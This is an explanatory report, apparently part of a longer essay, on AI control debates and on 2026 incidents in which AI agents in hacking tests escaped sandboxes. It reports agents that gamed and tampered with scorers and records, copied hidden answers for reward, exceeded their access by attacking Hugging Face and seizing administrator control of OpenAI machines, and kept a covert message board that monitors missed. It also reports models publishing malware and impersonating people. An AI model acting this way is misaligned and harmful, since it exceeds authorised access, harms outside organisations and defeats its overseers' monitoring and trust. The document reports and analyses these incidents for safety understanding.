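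In the discussion under his essay, Wentworth said he expected the same AIs to be making real discoveries in physics or biology, because people can check results in those fields more easily. Where checking is hard, the people who score an AI's answers have predictable biases, and an answer that appeals to those biases can earn more reward than a good one, so training favours slop. The few tests of research judgment in 2026 are compatible with this. AI did well in P-Zero's tests, which had checkable answers, and badly in Kirgis and colleagues' case studies, though the models were different. Wentworth's best guess is that strong AI needs another breakthrough as big as the transformer, and he accepts that this makes today's models a weaker guide to it.

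Shlegeris agreed that AI control has limits, but didn't think they justified giving it less than about 20% of all safety research. He thought stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research was clearly good, and that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were scheming too. For some questions, he suggested asking an AI twice in different words and comparing its explanations, since a liar would struggle to invent two consistent explanations for the same wrong answer. Wentworth thought a lie would more often look like a natural mistake, or like something most experts wrongly believe. Both explanations could then contain the same lie.

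In Wentworth's scenario, nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence if we measure it by when people die. But the company makes its fatal mistake earlier, by accepting the bad research while AI is still roughly human-level. Wentworth and Greenblatt therefore agree more than it seems about which period decides the outcome, though they disagree about what is most likely to go wrong in it.

### Dividing the risk

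One of Wentworth's readers illustrated his argument with numbers. The reader assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe from early AI and, if the world survived that, a 99% chance of catastrophe from superintelligence. The chance of surviving both is then 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Spending a billion dollars to halve the early risk raises this to 0.95%, while spending it to reduce the later risk from 99% to 98% raises it to 1.8%. The reader thought both were worth the money, but the second does far more good.

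A longer human-level period can change the best use of effort. The table illustrates this with invented figures, based on the assumption that more time gives early AIs more chances to cause a catastrophe but also lets people and AIs do more to make superintelligence safe. The later risk is the chance of catastrophe if the world survives the early period.

| Length of the human-level period | Early risk | Later risk | Chance of survival | If early risk is halved | If later risk falls by a tenth |
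|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2% | 80% | 19.6% | 19.8% | 27.4% |
| One year | 10% | 50% | 45.0% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Five years | 20% | 20% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 65.6% |

If the early period lasts one month, it accounts for 2 of the 80 percentage points of total risk. If it lasts one year, it accounts for 10 of 55, and if it lasts five years, 20 of 36. In this example, most of the danger lies in the early period only if that period lasts for years, which is also when halving the early risk becomes the better choice. Total risk is also lowest then, so a large early share doesn't mean a large total risk.

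Someone who agrees with MIRI would reject the table's figures for later risk. If that risk is 95% however long the human-level period lasts, the chance of survival with a five-year period is 4%. Halving the early risk raises that to only 4.5%, while cutting the later risk by a tenth raises it to 11.6%. Effort spent on the later risk then does more to improve the chance of survival in every row.

The example also treats the two risks as separate, but if the company catches an AI sabotaging tests of its successor, the later risk falls too. If halving the early risk also cut the later risk by a tenth, it would be the better choice even with a human-level period of only a month. But some of Wentworth's readers worried that methods for getting useful research out of untrusted AIs would speed up the race to superintelligence just as much. One also feared that preventing small disasters would leave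 people less alarmed than they should be.

### What would more time settle?

Much of this dispute is about takeoff speed, which determines how many months of AI labour a company can spend on safety, how long people can study each model, and how many chances a human-level AI has to escape. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI could pass through the human range in months, researchers may get little useful work out of it before it overtakes them. Greenblatt's handover would still need some time, though less than many people assume.

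The two sides would seem to disagree even if both expected the world to pause for ten years with human-level AI to help. Shlegeris would not expect disaster in that case, but he believes Yudkowsky still would. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky would consider the odds noticeably better but still think failure more likely than not. In that participant's account, Yudkowsky doubts that companies would do the work needed to keep their AIs under control for so long, and he thinks alignment requires hard philosophical work that companies aren't on course to do, even with AI to help them.

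More years wouldn't automatically resolve those doubts. Even if we agreed on how long the period will last, we still wouldn't know whether AIs will scheme, whether they would rather bargain than rebel, or whether people can recognise good safety research. Some of these questions may become easier with time because researchers can experiment, but others may stay hard, particularly if the important failures appear only when an AI is strong enough to win.

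The length of the human-level period would still matter for policy. Yudkowsky conceded that if the optimists could solve the technical problem with a couple more years of testing, the world might gain that time through less drastic measures than a complete shutdown. One participant in the discussion was about 60% confident that some of the philosophical work would take people a long time even with AI's help, and thought it would be crazy to put the chance below 15%. For him, a 15% chance was enough reason to want an indefinite pause. Shlegeris replied that if the chance were 15%, it could easily make more sense to work on the other 85% of cases.

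## What did the 2026 incidents show about the threat model?

Until the summer of 2026, the debate about lab escape relied mostly on forecasts and scenarios about fictional companies. Then, within two weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. None of the models was a superintelligence. OpenAI's case is the closest to the threat model because only its agents broke out of their own developer's systems.

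### How OpenAI's agents got out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model gets software with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct connection to the internet, but all the agents could fetch software packages from the same store inside OpenAI.

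Many of the agents probably had no honest way to pass. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. An agent stuck on one of these would look for another way to pass, and the package store was one of the few things it could reach.

On 8 July, one of these agents found that it could leave messages in the store for other agents. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it as a message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI let them study the transcripts on its premises for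 six days.

On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Somebody had left them exposed on the internet. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers the next day, and about 700 of them joined the attack. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of the company's server processes and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, when one of them couldn't access a file it needed for a training task and wrote a message asking others to upload it. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4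 July the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store, took it offline and fixed the flaw they knew about. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and the new message board appeared a day later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company failed to act on. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

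This complicates the argument that an AI should avoid taking many suspicious actions because each one might be noticed. Agents posted 1,953 messages in the board's first six hours. If each message had carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of raising the alarm, the agents would have had about a one-in-seven chance of going unnoticed for those six hours, and practically no chance of going unnoticed for the week. But apparently nobody was watching the board, so posting more messages did not make detection more likely. In June, people had noticed something very similar and let it continue.

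### A passing mark rather than power

The agents didn't need to attack anyone, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But reading the published paper about ExploitGym led them to believe that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI had never set up such a check, yet hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past it by swapping the test software for an easier version, altering their records or interfering with the grading.

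Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, which is that the agents were looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the later part of the attack better, because by then many agents were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's explanation may fit the earlier searches, when agents were asking one another for any material related to the test.

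Neither motive is a desire for power. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). But in trying to pass a test, the agents obtained stolen credentials, administrator rights and a secret way to communicate, all of which an AI seeking power would also want.

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own machines. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind, though there is no sign that those agents left them on purpose. The later agents used the keys to regain administrator access to the package store, then took administrator control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's cloud. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. This is the closest incident so far to Shlegeris's story of an AI taking over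 its datacentre, although OpenAI does not describe these agents faking what staff saw or starting more copies of themselves.

The agents' aims look more like those of Cotra's Alex, which wanted control of its own rewards. OpenAI also found that it had unknowingly rewarded cheating during training, as Karnofsky had feared. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got into the place where OpenAI kept that original, copied it exactly and earned a reward. Over one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often.

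### How well did the copies work together?

These agents coordinated by talking to each other, although Hubinger had thought that many copies of a model might find it hard to follow one plan. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget, and that second agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Agents also recruited others that had little budget left, and persuaded some to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the rest.

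Some of this worked badly. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. But the investigators thought the agents had together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with far more time.

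The agents showed little interest in hiding from people. At least 20% of those in the investigators' transcripts showed an interest in altering their records, and about 7% managed to make the record show one command while they ran another. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials. In the agents' written reasoning, the target was always the automated scorer, and they didn't seem interested in disguising that reasoning. An AI that was afraid of its developer would presumably have disguised its reasoning first. But people can read the same records as the scorer, so a trick that fools the scorer might well fool them too.

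### The other two cases

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs, according to figures the programmer Simon Willison quoted in a blog post on 30 July. Willison (2026) called the incidents similar to OpenAI's case but less impressive. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* explains that the models were attempting exercises that required them to find a flag on another machine in a made-up network. A fault in an outside partner's test environment had left the models connected to the real internet.

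The three models behaved differently when they reached real systems. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* presents Claude Opus 4.7 as the most serious case. It reached a database of real business records and kept attacking after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

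Mythos 5's reasoning counts against the hope that models will behave once they know the stakes. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office quotes Anthropic's admission that the model correctly saw that publishing the package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The office also complains that the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything either.

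AISI's case came from a test comparing two simulated networks, which seven models tried to break into over 122 runs. The *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, across 10 of those runs, that went beyond what the testers intended. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all activity within about an hour.

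Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, did so in one of its 35. These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's six in 141,006 runs, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while most of Anthropic's runs presumably had no way to reach a real target.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it began | OpenAI's own research systems | An outside partner's faulty test environment | AISI's test machines, with internet access allowed |
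| Models | Mainly an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one run |
| Work they were doing | Hacking test | Hacking tests | Hacking test |
| Apparent aim | Fooling the scorer on impossible tasks | Finding the flag | Solving the exercise |
| Time unnoticed | Nine days from the break-in; message boards since May | About three months for the earliest case | Up to three days |
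| Copies running outside control | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### Was any of this a rogue deployment?

In OpenAI's case, the agents sent commands outside the company and ran tools on Hugging Face's servers, but the models themselves stayed on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI's account of what the agents took includes credentials, code and private data but no model weights. They therefore escaped a sandbox but did not exfiltrate themselves.

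The OpenAI incident doesn't quite fit either definition of a rogue deployment. Under METR's definition, agents must be running without human knowledge or permission, but OpenAI had launched these agents itself and knew they were running, though not what they were doing. Under Redwood Research's definition, a copy of the model must be running outside the developer's safety measures. OpenAI had deliberately removed some of those measures, and the agents got around others.

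The definitions are about copies of a model, but here the agents' work outlasted any one copy. Most of the agents on the board stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because something outside the test ended their runs. Their messages stayed on the board, and later agents found it and copied its methods. AISI saw a simpler case, in which an agent left public instructions for using its accounts and later agents followed them. A company that carefully counts its running copies could still miss a project that passes from one set of agents to the next.

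The cases also fit poorly with the idea that an AI will get its chance because it does research inside the company. All of the agents were taking hacking tests, and AISI says none of its agents tried to break out of their sandbox or attack its systems. Anthropic ran its tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. Only OpenAI's agents reached anything that an AI plotting inside a lab would need, and they did so through a store of software packages, an ordinary kind of access that research agents would also need. The first notes came from agents working on tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet, so the habit could begin without a hacking test.

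None of the three cases involved research sabotage, but the investigation at OpenAI showed how hard such sabotage might be to recognise. The investigators had over a thousand transcripts to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The agents reading the transcripts made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to check, it replied that the first might have made the act sound too worrying.

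The investigators found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. They thought it might have adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. This is close to what Wentworth calls "slop", and to an observer it would look much the same as sabotage.

### Were the tests to blame?

An obvious objection is that the testers created conditions that made these incidents likely. They took models trained to be persistent, told them to hack something, removed the filters that would have stopped them, and often gave them a problem with no permitted solution. AISI hadn't told its agents what they mustn't do on the internet. A commenter on Cotra's account of the incident asked why OpenAI hadn't disconnected the machines from the internet. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response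 Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, emphasizes missed warnings and weak governance.

Part of this is well supported. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside the task when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. In preliminary experiments, that setup could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of the rate in the test conditions. This is more reassuring about customer use than about escape from a lab. Much of what happens inside a lab is training and testing, and OpenAI says that models at those stages often run without the safeguards of its public products.

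Faulty tests don't explain everything either. AISI found that a mistake in its instructions had led some agents to think, wrongly, that they couldn't succeed within the rules. But in other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise within the rules and still broke them. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that different models behaved very differently in the same tests, though the numbers are small.

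At OpenAI, 533 agents had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their peers. At least one agent refused, and called another agent's uploads malicious in its reasoning, which is included on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

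It is also unclear how far the agents understood that they were attacking real people, and AISI says its evidence on this is mixed. If an agent sincerely thinks it is in a game, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do to its own developer. But a developer can't rely on an agent to recognise that a situation is real and stop. Opus 4.7 carried on after realising that its attack was real, and Mythos 5 argued itself out of that conclusion.

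Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face case, since Hugging Face reported the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI's report lists several of the company's own failures. AISI also has no commercial motive for a stunt, because it doesn't sell models.

### A warning shot?

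Cotra drew the most alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the incident "a major warning shot" and fears it may be the last one people get. She had expected to find a few agents that had each broken out separately, probably to steal answers. Six months earlier, researchers knew of cheating such as a single agent editing a test so that its program passed. Cotra felt that the attack was more than halfway from that to an AI takeover that begins with the AI company.

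Cotra thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside their developer, and that the best agents will probably be able to do so within six months. Such a deployment could recruit each new model and weaken the company's monitoring while people handed over more and more of the work. Eventually the agents would control the company, and governments and armies might depend on them. Cotra acknowledges that the agents in July weren't trying hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have done so if they had been worried about people rather than a scorer.

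"More than half of the way" is an impression, since no scale exists to measure it. One reader listed ways AIs might take over, such as a sudden coup by robots or threats with nuclear weapons, and thought most of them wouldn't be possible within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months applied only to the first step, the hidden deployment. A third doubted that "rogue agency" accurately described a system that was just trying very hard to finish its task.

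The third reader's description of what happened seems right, but it isn't very comforting. Wanting a passing mark on an impossible task was enough to make the agents get around their supervision, but it gave them no reason to keep going once the test was over. A hidden deployment lasting months would need an aim that lasts as long, and nothing in these cases shows that the agents had one.

Cotra's view also isn't independent of the threat model. She and Greenblatt had written about AI takeover for years before they investigated this incident, and they might have been quick to see what they expected. But Cotra says she began with the wrong idea about five basic features of the case, including its scale and the agents' motives. The investigation's main findings come from messages and transcripts, so someone with a different outlook could check them if OpenAI allowed it.

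But OpenAI decided what the investigators could look at. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI restricted them to the events of 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but nearly everything they read dates from the later week. They did not examine how the behaviour had developed in training, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of that takeover, which is the event most like Shlegeris's story. A critic on LessWrong objected to OpenAI getting credit for an independent investigation on these terms, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash.

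### What the developers did next

OpenAI shut down the family of internal models by 23 July and locked away their weights, but found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. It has promised tighter barriers between its research machines and more automated monitoring of what its models write as they reason.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by the end of August the company was ready to restart them, with new rules for outside testers, and was moving 150 engineers to work mainly on security. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also promised a detailed analysis of its own incidents and AISI's.

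In that later analysis, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise deliberately broken so that it has no permitted solution. But it still finds the most worrying behaviour hard to identify before release, and expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. That weakens the hope that gradual progress will give developers early warnings. Anthropic did see the problem in models too weak to do lasting damage, but only after they had attacked real organisations, and only because another company's agents had been caught first.
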